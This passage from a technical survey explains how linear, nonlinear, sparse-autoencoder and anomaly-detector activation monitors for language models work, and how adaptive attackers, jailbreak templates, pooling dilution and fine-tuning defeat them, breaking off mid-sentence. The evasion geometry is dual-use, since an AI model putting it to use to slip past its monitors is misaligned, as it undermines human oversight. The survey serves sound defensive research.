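# How robust are linear probes, nonlinear probes, sparse-autoencoder monitors and anomaly detectors?

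## Four kinds of activation monitor and what robustness means

An activation monitor is a detector that reads a language model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes a text. It raises an alarm when those numbers resemble the ones that accompany a harmful request, a deceptive answer or whatever else the developer wants to catch. Researchers mostly work with four families: linear probes, nonlinear probes, monitors built on sparse autoencoders, and anomaly detectors. A monitor that does very well on data like its training data can still fail on other data, against people trying to evade it, or after the developer has retrained the model. Robustness is the extent to which it keeps working in those conditions.

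A user asks a chatbot to help assess the risk of a dam failing and adds that lives are at stake. This message comes from the data behind *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), in which McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained monitors to spot conversations where a bad answer could do real damage. They used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The model first splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; this message has 24. It then passes every token through 80 layers. After each layer, each token has its own list of 8,192 numbers, called its activation at that layer. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, so by the middle layers the activation for "failing" can reflect that the thing failing is a dam.

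McKenzie and colleagues read layer 31. For the dam message, that layer gives 24 lists of 8,192 numbers, or 196,608 in all, which the monitor has to turn into a single score. If the score is above a threshold, the system flags the message and may then refuse to answer or pass the conversation to a slower, more careful check. A message from the same dataset about designing a park that everyone will love should score below the threshold.

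The appeal of activation monitors is that they add little computation, since the model computes its activations anyway. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their simplest probe uses about 8,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 140 billion for having Llama-3.3-70B read the conversation a second time as a judge.

### How a probe scores a token

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) defines a probe as an estimator combined with a pooling strategy. This definition is useful because it separates two decisions that people often conflate. The estimator turns a single activation into a score, and the pooling strategy combines the scores of all the tokens into one score for the text.

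A linear probe scores an activation x with a weighted sum of its coordinates:

s(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The weights w define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far x lies along it. To find the weights, a developer needs labelled harmful and harmless examples. Logistic regression adjusts the weights step by step until they separate the two groups as well as they can. A cruder method sets the weights to the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one, w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, and needs no further fitting.

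An MLP probe (short for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) puts a nonlinear step in between:

s(x) = v·ReLU(Ax + c)

A is a matrix of learned weights, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Raising one coordinate by a given amount always changes a linear probe's score by the same amount, but in an MLP probe the effect can depend on the values of the other coordinates. An MLP probe is trained on the same labelled examples as a linear probe, but it has more weights to fit and the result depends more on the random starting point. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, deal with this by training each design from 100 random starts and keeping the probe that does best on validation data. Linear and MLP probes are both dense probes, meaning classifiers trained on all the coordinates of the raw activation.

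### How a probe pools the scores

The dam message has 24 token scores, while a long prompt may have a million. The simplest pooling rule is the mean. With a linear probe, averaging the activations and scoring the average gives the same result as scoring every token and averaging the scores. With an MLP probe the two orders give different results, so "an MLP probe with mean pooling" can describe two different monitors.

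An attention probe learns how much each token should count. It has two learned vectors, a query q and a value vector v:

score = Σₜ aₜ (v·xₜ), where aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q·xⱼ)

The weights aₜ are positive and add up to one. Training needs a label for each text but none for individual tokens, because the probe learns from the text labels which tokens to weight most. *ReLope* (2026), a paper on choosing between models, starts its query near zero, which gives all tokens nearly equal weight. Its attention probe therefore starts close to mean pooling, and any departure from that is learned from the training data.

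Other rules use a peak score. The maximum rule takes the highest token score. A rolling window averages the scores over a fixed number of neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average. McKenzie and colleagues use 40 tokens, while Kramár and colleagues use 10 and add attention weights inside the window. In an exponential moving average, each new value is half the current token's score plus half the previous value, so earlier tokens count for less. The rule then takes the highest value. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, train such a probe with ordinary mean pooling and switch to the moving average only when they run the probe, so the moving average needs no training data of its own.

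An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. Suppose harmful tokens score 5 and all others score 0. The first text has 1,000 tokens, including a ten-token harmful passage in the middle. The second has a million tokens and contains the same passage. The third is harmless, but one of its 1,000 tokens scores 5 by accident. For the attention row, suppose the query and value vectors both equal w.

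| Pooling rule | Formula | Harmful passage in 1,000 tokens | Harmful passage in 1,000,000 tokens | Harmless text, one stray token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) Σₜ sₜ | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| Last token | sₙ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention | Σₜ aₜ sₜ | 3.0 | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| Maximum | maxₜ sₜ | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rolling window of 10 | highest mean of 10 neighbours | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Moving average | maxₜ eₜ, with eₜ = ½sₜ + ½eₜ₋₁ | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

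Taking the mean of the token scores dilutes a harmful passage when the text is long. Attention weighting dilutes it too, though more slowly, because the small weights on a million other tokens add up. Taking the maximum detects the passage at any length but doesn't distinguish it from a stray harmless token that scores high, so false alarms become more common as texts get longer. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores high by accident, about 1% of harmless 1,000-token texts contain such a token, and practically every harmless million-token text does.

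The example favors the rolling window because the passage happens to fill it exactly. It also understates the value of the mean, since whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. For that task, McKenzie and colleagues got their best results with rules that use every token.

Pooling also makes the word "linear" ambiguous. An attention probe may score each token with a weighted sum of its activations, but its score for the whole text isn't linear in the activations, because the attention weights aₜ also depend on them. Kramár and colleagues also run every activation through an MLP before the attention step. So when an attention probe outperforms "a linear probe", the gain may come from nonlinear token scores, better pooling, or both.

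### Sparse-autoencoder monitors

A dense probe starts from coordinates that mean nothing in particular to a human reader. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a few active features out of many thousands. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) gives the usual form, here with simpler letters:

z = σ(Ex + e), x̂ = Dz + d

The matrix E turns the activation x into a much longer list z, and the function σ sets most entries of z to zero. The matrix D rebuilds an approximation x̂ from z. Training minimizes the squared distance between x and x̂ while keeping z sparse. Each entry of z is an SAE latent. Researchers often have another language model read the texts on which a latent is active and write a short description of it. For example, one latent in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues has the description "mentions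 of living rooms".

The simplest SAE monitor raises a flag when one chosen latent exceeds a threshold. This monitor is similar to a linear probe, because a latent in the formula above is σ applied to a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. Unlike a probe's weights, however, the SAE's weights were learned to reconstruct activations, without labels for what counts as harmful.

The other common design feeds several latents to a classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues compare each latent's average activity in the two labelled groups, keep the k latents with the largest difference, and fit a logistic regression on those. In most of their tests, k is 16 or 128, out of 16,000 to a million latents.

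The two designs need quite different training data. Training the SAE takes a very large number of activations but no labels, and developers can download a trained SAE for some open models. A classifier on top of the SAE needs labelled examples, as a dense probe does. A single-latent monitor only needs someone to choose the latent, which is quick but misleading if the latent's description is wrong.

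### Anomaly detectors

Dense probes and SAE classifiers need examples of what they are meant to detect, but developers fit an anomaly detector to normal activations only. It then flags activations that lie far from these. Many papers call it an out-of-distribution detector.

The standard measure of "far" is the Mahalanobis distance. With μ as the mean of the normal activations and C as their covariance matrix, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together:

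D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ))

This effectively measures distance in units of the data's spread in each direction. Suppose two coordinates of normal activations vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. A shift of 5 along the first counts as 0.5 standard deviations. A shift of 0.5 along the second is ten times smaller in plain distance but counts as 5 standard deviations. The detector is therefore most sensitive in directions where normal activations vary least.

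Estimating C is the hard part, because for activations with 4,096 coordinates it has more than eight million separate entries, and a developer may have only a few hundred examples. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) uses 200. It keeps only the spread of each coordinate, ignoring how coordinates vary together, and measures the change from one layer to the next instead of the activation itself. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) blends the estimated matrix with a simple one that treats all directions alike.

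A reconstruction-error detector takes a different route. It runs the activation through an autoencoder and uses the size of the mistake as its score:

r(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

An autoencoder trained only on normal data should reconstruct normal data well and other data badly. *APT-LLM* (2025), which looks for intruders in computer logs, sets its threshold at a chosen percentile of the reconstruction error on normal records. A sparse autoencoder can be used in the same way. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) combines its reconstruction error with a measure of how many latents an input activates and how unusual they are. The same network can therefore serve both an SAE monitor, which uses the active latents, and an anomaly detector, which treats poor reconstruction as a sign of an anomaly. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tries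 a simpler measure, the number of latents active on a new input that were never active on the trusted data.

Anomaly detectors need no harmful examples, but how unusual an input is can be a poor guide to whether it is harmful. A harmless request in a rare language may lie further from the normal data than an attack in plain English. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* raises this problem with detectors trained only on benign inputs. Its own method subtracts the distance to known malicious examples from the distance to benign ones. This helps separate unusual inputs from harmful ones, but it requires harmful examples, so the method is not a pure anomaly detector by the definition above.

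### Five levels of pressure

Calling a monitor robust means little without saying what it is robust to. The tests in this field fall into five levels, and a monitor can pass one level and fail the next.

1. Under ordinary distribution shift nobody is attacking. The data the monitor meets simply differ from the data it was trained on. McKenzie and colleagues train on synthetic requests and test on real medical and mental-health conversations. Kantamneni and colleagues test some of their probes on text in another language.
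2. A fixed set of known attacks contains jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Their makers wrote them earlier, with no knowledge of this monitor.
3. A black-box adaptive attacker knows that there is a monitor, sees only what comes out of the system, and changes the request in response.
4. A white-box adaptive attacker has the weights of the model and of the monitor, and can compute exactly how any change to the input would move the score.
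5. Fine-tuning changes the monitored model itself. The same text now produces different activations, while a frozen monitor still scores them with its old weights.

The biggest qualitative change is from the second level to the third, because an adaptive attacker searches for the prompts that the monitor misses. If a monitor misses 5% of harmful prompts on a fixed test set, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of getting at least one through. But failed attempts trigger alarms, and a provider that acts on the first alarm may stop the attacker before the twentieth attempt.

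Quite a few encouraging results belong to the second level, whatever their titles suggest. Cunningham and colleagues test their probes on prompts from professional red-teamers, people paid to break a company's defences, but warn that the red-teamers were attacking other models and didn't know about the probes. *MechAudit-40* (2026), which covers 40 kinds of attack, also distinguishes transfer to new data from adaptive robustness and tests only transfer.

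Whether an attack counts as adaptive depends partly on the definition. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack adaptive only if the attacker used the output of the monitor, or of another monitor of the same family, to build it. Someone who rewords a request because the model refused is adapting to the model, not to the monitor. The paper also describes a case between black-box and white-box access. If a monitor is public and contains nothing secret, an attacker can study their own exact copy, so it no longer matters that the provider hides the deployed one.

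White-box access is a worst case. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as complete knowledge of a model's architecture, weights and gradients (how the output responds to small changes), which customers of a commercial chatbot don't have. Fine-tuning differs a little from the rest of the list because it needs no attacker, only a routine update by the developer.

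### How to measure a monitor, and how to compare two

Researchers most often report AUROC, the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can compute it without choosing a threshold. It can therefore be a poor guide to how a monitor will perform in use, which depends on the threshold chosen.

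The threshold determines both the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, and recall, which is the share of harmful cases that it catches. Harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, so the FPR has to be small. A service with a million harmless requests a day and an FPR of 1% gets 10,000 false alarms daily. Recall at a fixed FPR is a monitor's recall at the threshold that gives a stated FPR, often 1% or 0.1%.

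A monitor can have a good AUROC but very poor recall. Suppose monitor A scores 100,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests. Of the harmless ones, 98,000 are everyday questions that score below every harmful request. The other 2,000 are computer security questions from students and professionals, and they look a lot like attacks. Only 100 of the harmful requests score above all of these security questions. The other 900 score just below them, but above all the everyday questions.

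A random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one whenever the harmless one is an everyday question, which is 98% of the time, and in a tenth of the remaining 2%. The AUROC is therefore 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.982. At an FPR of 0.1%, which allows 100 false alarms, the threshold has to be near the top of the security questions' scores. Only the 100 highest-scoring attacks score above it, so monitor A misses the other 900.

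Monitor B scores 800 of the harmful requests above every harmless one. The scores of the other 200 are distributed like those of harmless requests, so the monitor's AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

| | AUROC | Harmful requests caught at 0.1% FPR | Harmful requests caught at 2% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 0.982 | 100 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Monitor B | 0.90 | 800 of 1,000 | 804 of 1,000 |

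Any monitor can raise its recall by flagging more inputs, so a recall figure means almost nothing without its FPR, and two recall figures are comparable only at the same FPR. If one paper reported 100% recall for monitor A at a 2% FPR and another reported 80% recall for monitor B at a 0.1% FPR, A would seem better, even though B catches eight times as many positives as A when both have a 0.1% FPR.

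Using the same threshold for different probes is not enough either, because their scores are on different scales. Bajwa and Poesio note that the scores are centred on zero for logistic regression but not for a difference-of-means probe.

The gap between the two measures also appears in real monitors. The attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but on the test data their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues use a log-space AUROC, which covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and spaces them logarithmically to give the low rates more weight.

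Papers on attacks often report an attack success rate instead, the share of attacks that succeed, but they define it differently. Min and colleagues measure the share of inputs meant to cause misbehaviour that pass the detector. Aremu and colleagues measure the share of actually harmful responses that the monitor fails to flag, which is one minus recall on those responses. A jailbreak that passes the monitor but gets a useless answer is a success under the first definition and is excluded from the second. Both rates need to be reported with an FPR, since a monitor that flags every message has an attack success rate of zero.

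Monitors compared at an equal FPR must also be tested on the same harmless data, because a 1% rate is easy to reach on small talk but not on questions from security students. The rate users get can also differ from the one the developer set. Min and colleagues set their threshold for 10% false alarms on clean calibration examples, but in their tests of models with planted backdoors, the average rate was between 12.5% and 15.7%, depending on the model.

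## What geometry and theory predict

Every monitor divides the space of possible activations into a part that triggers an alarm and a part that doesn't. The monitor's formula determines the shape of both parts, so some weaknesses are predictable before testing.

### Linear probes and the distance to the boundary

A linear probe flags an activation x when w·x + b is above zero. The points that score exactly zero form a flat boundary, and the probe treats everything on one side of it as harmful. The distance from x to the boundary, also called the margin, is

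distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, with w = (3, 4) and b = −10. The activation (6, 8) scores 18 + 32 − 10 = 40. Since ‖w‖ is 5, it lies 8 units from the boundary, and the shortest way out of the flagged half ends at (1.2, 1.6). The division by ‖w‖ is necessary because doubling w and b doubles every score without moving the boundary, so a high score alone is no evidence of a wide margin. In a model with 8,192 coordinates, a shift of 8 units can consist of changes of about 0.09 in each coordinate.

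The harmless half has no outer edge. The activation (−1000, −1000) scores −7,010, so it looks extremely safe even if no training example was near it. Moving an activation at right angles to w doesn't change its score. For example, (4006, −2992) is 5,000 units away from (6, 8), and both score 40. An activation with 8,192 coordinates can move in 8,191 independent directions without changing its score.

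How much this matters depends on where harmful activations move when the input changes. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) trained probes on plainly worded harmful and harmless prompts for three open models. Each probe reads 64 learned directions of the activation at the prompt's last token. The probes caught about 95% of new harmful requests, but only 64% to 87% of the same requests inside jailbreak templates. Doda then subtracted the average activation for harmless training prompts from the average for missed jailbreaks. Only 2.4% to 3.5% of the difference's squared length lay within the 64 directions that the probe reads.

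That leaves 96% to 98% outside, which should be compared with a baseline. If activations have 4,096 coordinates, a random direction has on average 64/4,096, or 1.6%, of its squared length within the span of any 64 directions. Even the difference between harmful and harmless training prompts, which the probes were built to find, had only 9% to 13%. The probes still did poorly, because they captured only about twice as much of the missed jailbreaks' difference from harmless prompts as they would of a random difference.

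### The bounded region of an anomaly detector

An anomaly detector based on Mahalanobis distance accepts a limited region around the normal data. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, use a form of the distance that makes the region's shape easy to see:

D² = Σᵢ yᵢ² / λᵢ

Here yᵢ is how far the activation lies from the mean along the i-th principal direction of the normal data, and λᵢ is the variance of the normal data in that direction.

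In a two-dimensional example, the variances are 16 and 0.25, and the detector raises an alarm when D exceeds 3. If the normal data are Gaussian, this threshold flags about 1% of them. The detector accepts activations inside an ellipse that extends 12 units to each side of the mean in the wide direction and 1.5 units in the narrow one. The table compares this detector with a linear probe that flags any activation whose first coordinate exceeds 6.

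| Activation | Probe score | Linear probe | D | Anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 0) | 3 | flags | 2.25 | accepts |
| (0, 2) | −6 | accepts | 4 | flags |
| (−300, 0) | −306 | accepts | 75 | flags |
| (5, 1) | −1 | accepts | 2.36 | accepts |

Each of the first two activations gets past one monitor but not the other. The detector also flags the remote activation (−300, 0), which the probe scores as very safe. If (5, 1) is harmful, both monitors miss it.

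The accepted region is much looser in a real model. Suppose normal activations follow a bell curve in each of 4,096 directions. D² then averages 4,096, and the threshold for a 1% false positive rate is about 4,310. A typical activation can move more than 14 standard deviations along a single direction before D² reaches that threshold, because the threshold has to allow for ordinary variation in the other 4,095 directions.

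*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) measured this effect in image classifiers. When the detector used only the directions that best separated normal images from a known set of foreign ones, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one set of foreign images made detection worse on other sets, so a developer who doesn't know which anomalies to expect can't pick the right directions in advance.

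Sometimes no choice of directions separates abnormal inputs from normal ones. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs as abnormal. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily because the classifier had not been trained to tell them apart, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance. Similarly, a detector that flags only activations outside a bounded region will miss harmful activations inside it.

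Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the Mahalanobis detector mostly used directions that hardly mattered for the classifier's own task. In an image classifier with 512 features, the nine principal directions with the most variance were enough for the full classification accuracy of 94.1%, yet removing them left the detector's AUROC at 0.94. If language models are similar, a Mahalanobis detector will be good at detecting odd inputs and poor at detecting changes in what the model mainly represents, which could well include whether a request is harmful.

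### What sparse-autoencoder latents add

Write e for the encoder weights of one SAE latent and b for its offset. The latent's value is ReLU(e·x + b). For any threshold τ of zero or more,

ReLU(e·x + b) > τ exactly when e·x + (b − τ) > 0

This is a linear probe with weights e and offset b − τ. If e = (3, 4), b = −10 and τ = 0, it flags the same activations as the probe at the start of this section, with the same 8-unit margin at (6, 8).

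Sparsity means that few activations lie in the flagged half of the space, but it doesn't move activations further from the boundary. ReLU can also hide how close a miss was, because it returns zero both for an activation just short of the boundary and for one far short of it, while a linear probe gives them different scores.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) derive the same half-space in *Projecting Assumptions* for JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has a learned threshold. TopK SAEs instead keep only the k highest values and set the rest to zero, so a latent can drop out because others rose above it, even if its own weighted sum hasn't changed. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that this makes the active region smaller than the half-space and may break it into pieces. A monitor on one TopK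 latent can therefore fail to flag inputs that a linear probe with the same weights would flag.

Several latents can pick out concepts that one can't, depending on how the monitor combines them. A monitor that requires all of them to be active flags the intersection of their half-spaces. Zhang and colleagues prove that a finite number of ReLU latents can pick out a concept in this way only if no other data lie inside the concept's convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all its examples. Suppose activations have one coordinate, with harmful ones near −5 and +5 and harmless ones near 0. Any interval that contains both harmful groups also contains the harmless one, so adding latents to the intersection can't help.

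A classifier that adds latents up can handle this case. Let z₁ = ReLU(x − 2) and z₂ = ReLU(−x − 2), and suppose the classifier flags x when z₁ + z₂ − 1 is positive. The score is 2 at both −5 and +5, and −1 at 0. A logistic regression on ReLU latents is thus an MLP probe, v·ReLU(Ax + c), in which SAE training has already fixed A and c without labels. With 128 latents, the larger of the two sizes that Kantamneni and colleagues mostly use, its score is unaffected by changes along at least 8,064 independent directions of an activation with 8,192 coordinates.

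Zhang and colleagues note that a group of latents can separate a concept from all other available data and still include large regions where no data lie. More latents can fit the concept more tightly, but the number needed depends on how many dimensions the concept occupies. For a smooth convex concept in r dimensions, their bound on the error of m latents shrinks in proportion to m^(−2/(r−1)). Halving the bound takes twice as many latents in 3 dimensions and 32 times as many in 11.

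Models don't always represent a concept as a half-space. Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier findings that models arrange the days of the week in a circle and that refusal and role-play involve several axes. In their own experiments, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs failed to recover concepts that a flat boundary can't separate.

The SAE also fails to reconstruct part of the activation x. If x changes without changing any latent's value, the reconstruction x̂ stays the same and the whole change goes into the error x − x̂. A monitor that reads only latents can't detect such a change, however many it reads.

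Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in three open models. A linear function of the activation predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. They conclude that the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. A dense probe can read these subspaces directly. The models also use the information the SAEs miss, since leaving it out made their predictions worse, roughly in proportion to its size. A larger SAE is not an easy fix, because the passages that larger SAEs reconstructed poorly were mostly the same ones that smaller SAEs did.

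The same work found that, on ordinary text, a linear function of the activation predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Most of the variation in the error's size therefore comes from routine differences between activations. A detector that treats a large error as an anomaly would have to correct for these differences before a high score was good evidence of one.

### What a nonlinear boundary adds

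An MLP probe can learn a classifier like the two-latent one, with a boundary that bends around both harmful groups, but this doesn't make its scores reliable far from the training data. In the example, an activation of 1,000 scores 998 − 1 = 997, so the probe classifies it as harmful with near certainty. Suppose the labels were swapped, so that the harmful examples lay near 0 and the harmless ones near −5 and +5. The same network with its signs reversed would fit the new labels perfectly and give 1,000 a score of −997, classifying it as harmless with equal confidence. The training data has no examples near 1,000 in either case.

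*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this holds for ReLU networks in general, under a mild condition on their weights. A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region its output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. An input that moves outwards from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there, the gap between the classes' scores almost always grows without limit, and the network's confidence in one class approaches 100%.

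It is unclear how much the theorem matters in practice for activation monitors. Hein and colleagues note that it doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, and the range of activations that real text can produce may also be too limited for it to apply. The theorem does mean that an MLP probe's high confidence can't be taken as a sign that the probe was trained on similar activations.

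Classifiers can be designed to avoid high confidence far from their training data. Hein and colleagues show that a network made of bell-shaped functions centred on the training examples gives all classes nearly equal probability when the input is far from every example. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class whose score overtakes those of the original classes as the input moves away from the data. A probe with such a class could label an unusual activation "neither", which would make it partly an anomaly detector.

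Giving a probe more capacity doesn't reliably make up for missing training examples. When Doda widened the probes from 64 to 1,024 directions and kept the training data the same, jailbreak detection rose from 72% to 78% on Llama-3.1-8B, stayed near 87% on Mistral-7B, and fell from 64% to 56% on OLMo3-7B.

### Pooling and its price in false alarms

Pooling the token scores can open another gap. Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, of which 20 consecutive ones are harmful and score +5, while the other 9,980 score −1. The mean is

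(20 × 5 − 9,980 × 1) / 10,000 = −0.988

or about −0.99. A completely harmless text would score −1. To tell the two apart, the developer would need harmless texts whose means agree to within about a hundredth. With a threshold of zero, 20 harmful tokens outweigh at most 100 harmless ones, so the mean misses the passage in any text longer than 120 tokens. In the 10,000-token text, about a sixth of the tokens would have to be harmful before the mean became positive.

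A rolling window of 10 tokens gives +5 however long the text is, but the threshold has to rise with the text's length to keep false alarms down. Suppose the scores of harmless windows follow a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and count the 10,000 tokens as 1,000 independent windows. For a single window, a threshold of 1.33 gives a 1% false positive rate. To keep the rate at 1% of whole texts, the developer has to raise the threshold to about 3.3 for 10,000 tokens and about 4.2 for a million. The passage that scores +5 is still above both thresholds, but one that scores +3 falls below both. Real scores may produce extreme values more often than a bell curve does, in which case the threshold has to rise further.

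Doda's results show both sides of this trade-off. In the 279 missed jailbreaks where Doda could locate the original request inside the template, the probe always scored the request as harmful at its own tokens, but the score had fallen by the last token. Taking the maximum over all tokens caught 100% of jailbreaks, but it also flagged 100% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a collection of safe requests that look dangerous. Doda kept the threshold set for the last token, so the experiment shows the danger of changing the pooling rule without recalibrating, and a recalibrated maximum might do better. Kramár and colleagues likewise found that attention probes flagged too many long texts.

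### A limit on robust detectors

Developers can also let a monitor reject an input as suspicious instead of labelling it harmful or harmless. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that rejecting manipulated inputs has only a limited advantage over labelling them correctly, even though it looks much easier.

Tramèr calls a detector robust at distance ε on an input x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. The theorem shows that any such detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust at distance ε/2. The classifier's failure rate at ε/2 is no higher than the detector's at ε.

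The construction runs the detector on an altered input x̂ and uses the detector's label if it gives one. If the detector rejects x̂, the construction searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for an input x′ that the detector accepts, and uses the label of x′.

To see why this works, suppose that x̂ lies within ε/2 of the original x. The search always finds an input, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any x′ it finds lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x. The detector is robust at that distance and has accepted x′, so its label for x′ must be correct. The only drawback is that the search may take impossibly long. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

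The slow classifier can be used to check published claims because it needs no more training data than the detector. Researchers know of no way to make classifiers much more robust through extra computing time alone. So if a detector's results imply a slow classifier far more robust than any known classifier, either the detector is an unrecognized breakthrough or its developers tested it too weakly.

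Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors for manipulated images. In 12 cases, the implied classifier was much more robust than any known at the time. One detector had a claimed accuracy of 75% on a standard set of small photographs at a distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known one had 30%. These gaps arose mainly because most of the tests used fixed attacks, not adaptive ones. Other researchers later broke many of the detectors.

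Some defences come with a mathematical proof of their robustness, so their figures can't be inflated. Their results match the theorem's factor of two almost exactly. The best such classifier had 39% accuracy at distance 4/255, and the best such detector had 37% at twice that distance, 8/255.

For text the theorem holds only loosely. Its proof needs a measure of distance under which going directly from x to x′ is never longer than going through x̂. The number of inserted, deleted or replaced words meets this requirement, but it is a poor measure of what an attacker may do, because a complete rewording can leave a harmful request intact, while adding the word "not" can make it harmless. Sameness of meaning would be a better criterion, but it isn't a distance, since a series of rewordings that each seem to preserve the meaning can still change it. There is also no record of how robust the best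 classifiers are to rewordings, comparable to the one for images.

Distance between activations does meet the requirement, so the theorem applies exactly to a monitor that answers "harmful", "harmless" or "abnormal", as long as robustness means tolerating shifts in the activation. But attackers choose words, and a rewording may move the activation by ε or more.

### The behaviour an attacker has to preserve

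These arguments mostly favor the attacker, who can alter activations in a huge space that the monitor doesn't cover. But an attacker who wants harmful output can't use most of that space, because the model must still produce the output from the altered activations. If an alteration also stops the harmful behaviour, the monitor's failure to flag it does no harm.

Let H be the set of activations, at the layer and tokens that the monitor reads, from which the rest of the model goes on to produce the harmful behaviour. A monitor is certain to catch the behaviour only if it flags every activation in H. For a linear probe, this means

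w·x + b > 0 for every x in H

A useful monitor must also leave ordinary harmless activations alone, so a linear probe works only if a flat boundary separates them from H.

Whether this is true depends on the model as well as the probe. Suppose a model produces harmful text whenever the first coordinate of its activation exceeds 4. The second coordinate was also high in the harmful training examples, so the probe learned the score 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and flags activations that score above 2. It flags (5, 0), which scores 3, but misses (5, −4), which scores −0.2, although the model still produces the harmful text. A probe that read only x₁, with a threshold of 4, couldn't fail in this way. Detection is guaranteed only when the monitor reads something that the behaviour requires. The monitor must also cover any other route by which the model can produce the same behaviour, and it must read a layer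 and token where the relevant information is present.

Ordinary probes may not meet this standard. Doda points to earlier evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal as separate concepts, each possibly with several directions. A probe trained on harmful and harmless requests may therefore track whether the model recognizes a request as harmful, and the model might be able to comply without recognizing that it is harmful. Doda's test doesn't settle whether probes meet the standard, because it counts a jailbreak as missed whether or not the model then gave a harmful answer.

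The closest experiment comes from computer security. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) studied detectors of malicious PDF files. It looked for conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the file's malicious function. One detector used 6,087 features, of which only 8 were conserved. When ordinary statistical selection was used to pick the 8 most useful features, only 3 of those it picked were conserved. Many features that correlate with malice, such as a missing author name, just reflect the attacker's laziness and are easy to change.

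The original detector withstood a strong automated attack on 16% of malicious files. A detector with only the 8 conserved features withstood it on all of them, but it performed poorly at low false positive rates, and other attacks designed for it succeeded. Keeping all the features and retraining the detector on simulated attacks that left the conserved ones unchanged worked better. The retrained detector withstood the attack on 87% of the files, compared with 62% when the simulated attacks could change any feature.

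Some combined detectors for language models rely on the same constraint, but it is harder to find what is conserved in a language model. Tong and colleagues could run an altered file to see whether it still did damage. The developer of an activation monitor would have to change the activations and check which changes stop the harmful behaviour, but a finite number of checks can't rule out that the model could produce the behaviour another way.

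## Dense probes under typing errors, numerical noise and new data

The recall a monitor loses to users' accidental changes is a lower bound on what an attacker can make it lose, because the attacker can make the same changes deliberately. For example, if typing errors lower recall by 12 percentage points, an attacker can lower it by at least that much without knowing anything about the monitor, provided the model still understands the request.

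### Typing errors

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, measured what typing errors do to activations and to the probes that read them. They first took 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words and replaced single letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. In all three models they tried (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B), the activation at the altered token kept roughly the same length but turned by 43° to 56° on average. An activation of length R that turns by an angle θ moves a distance of

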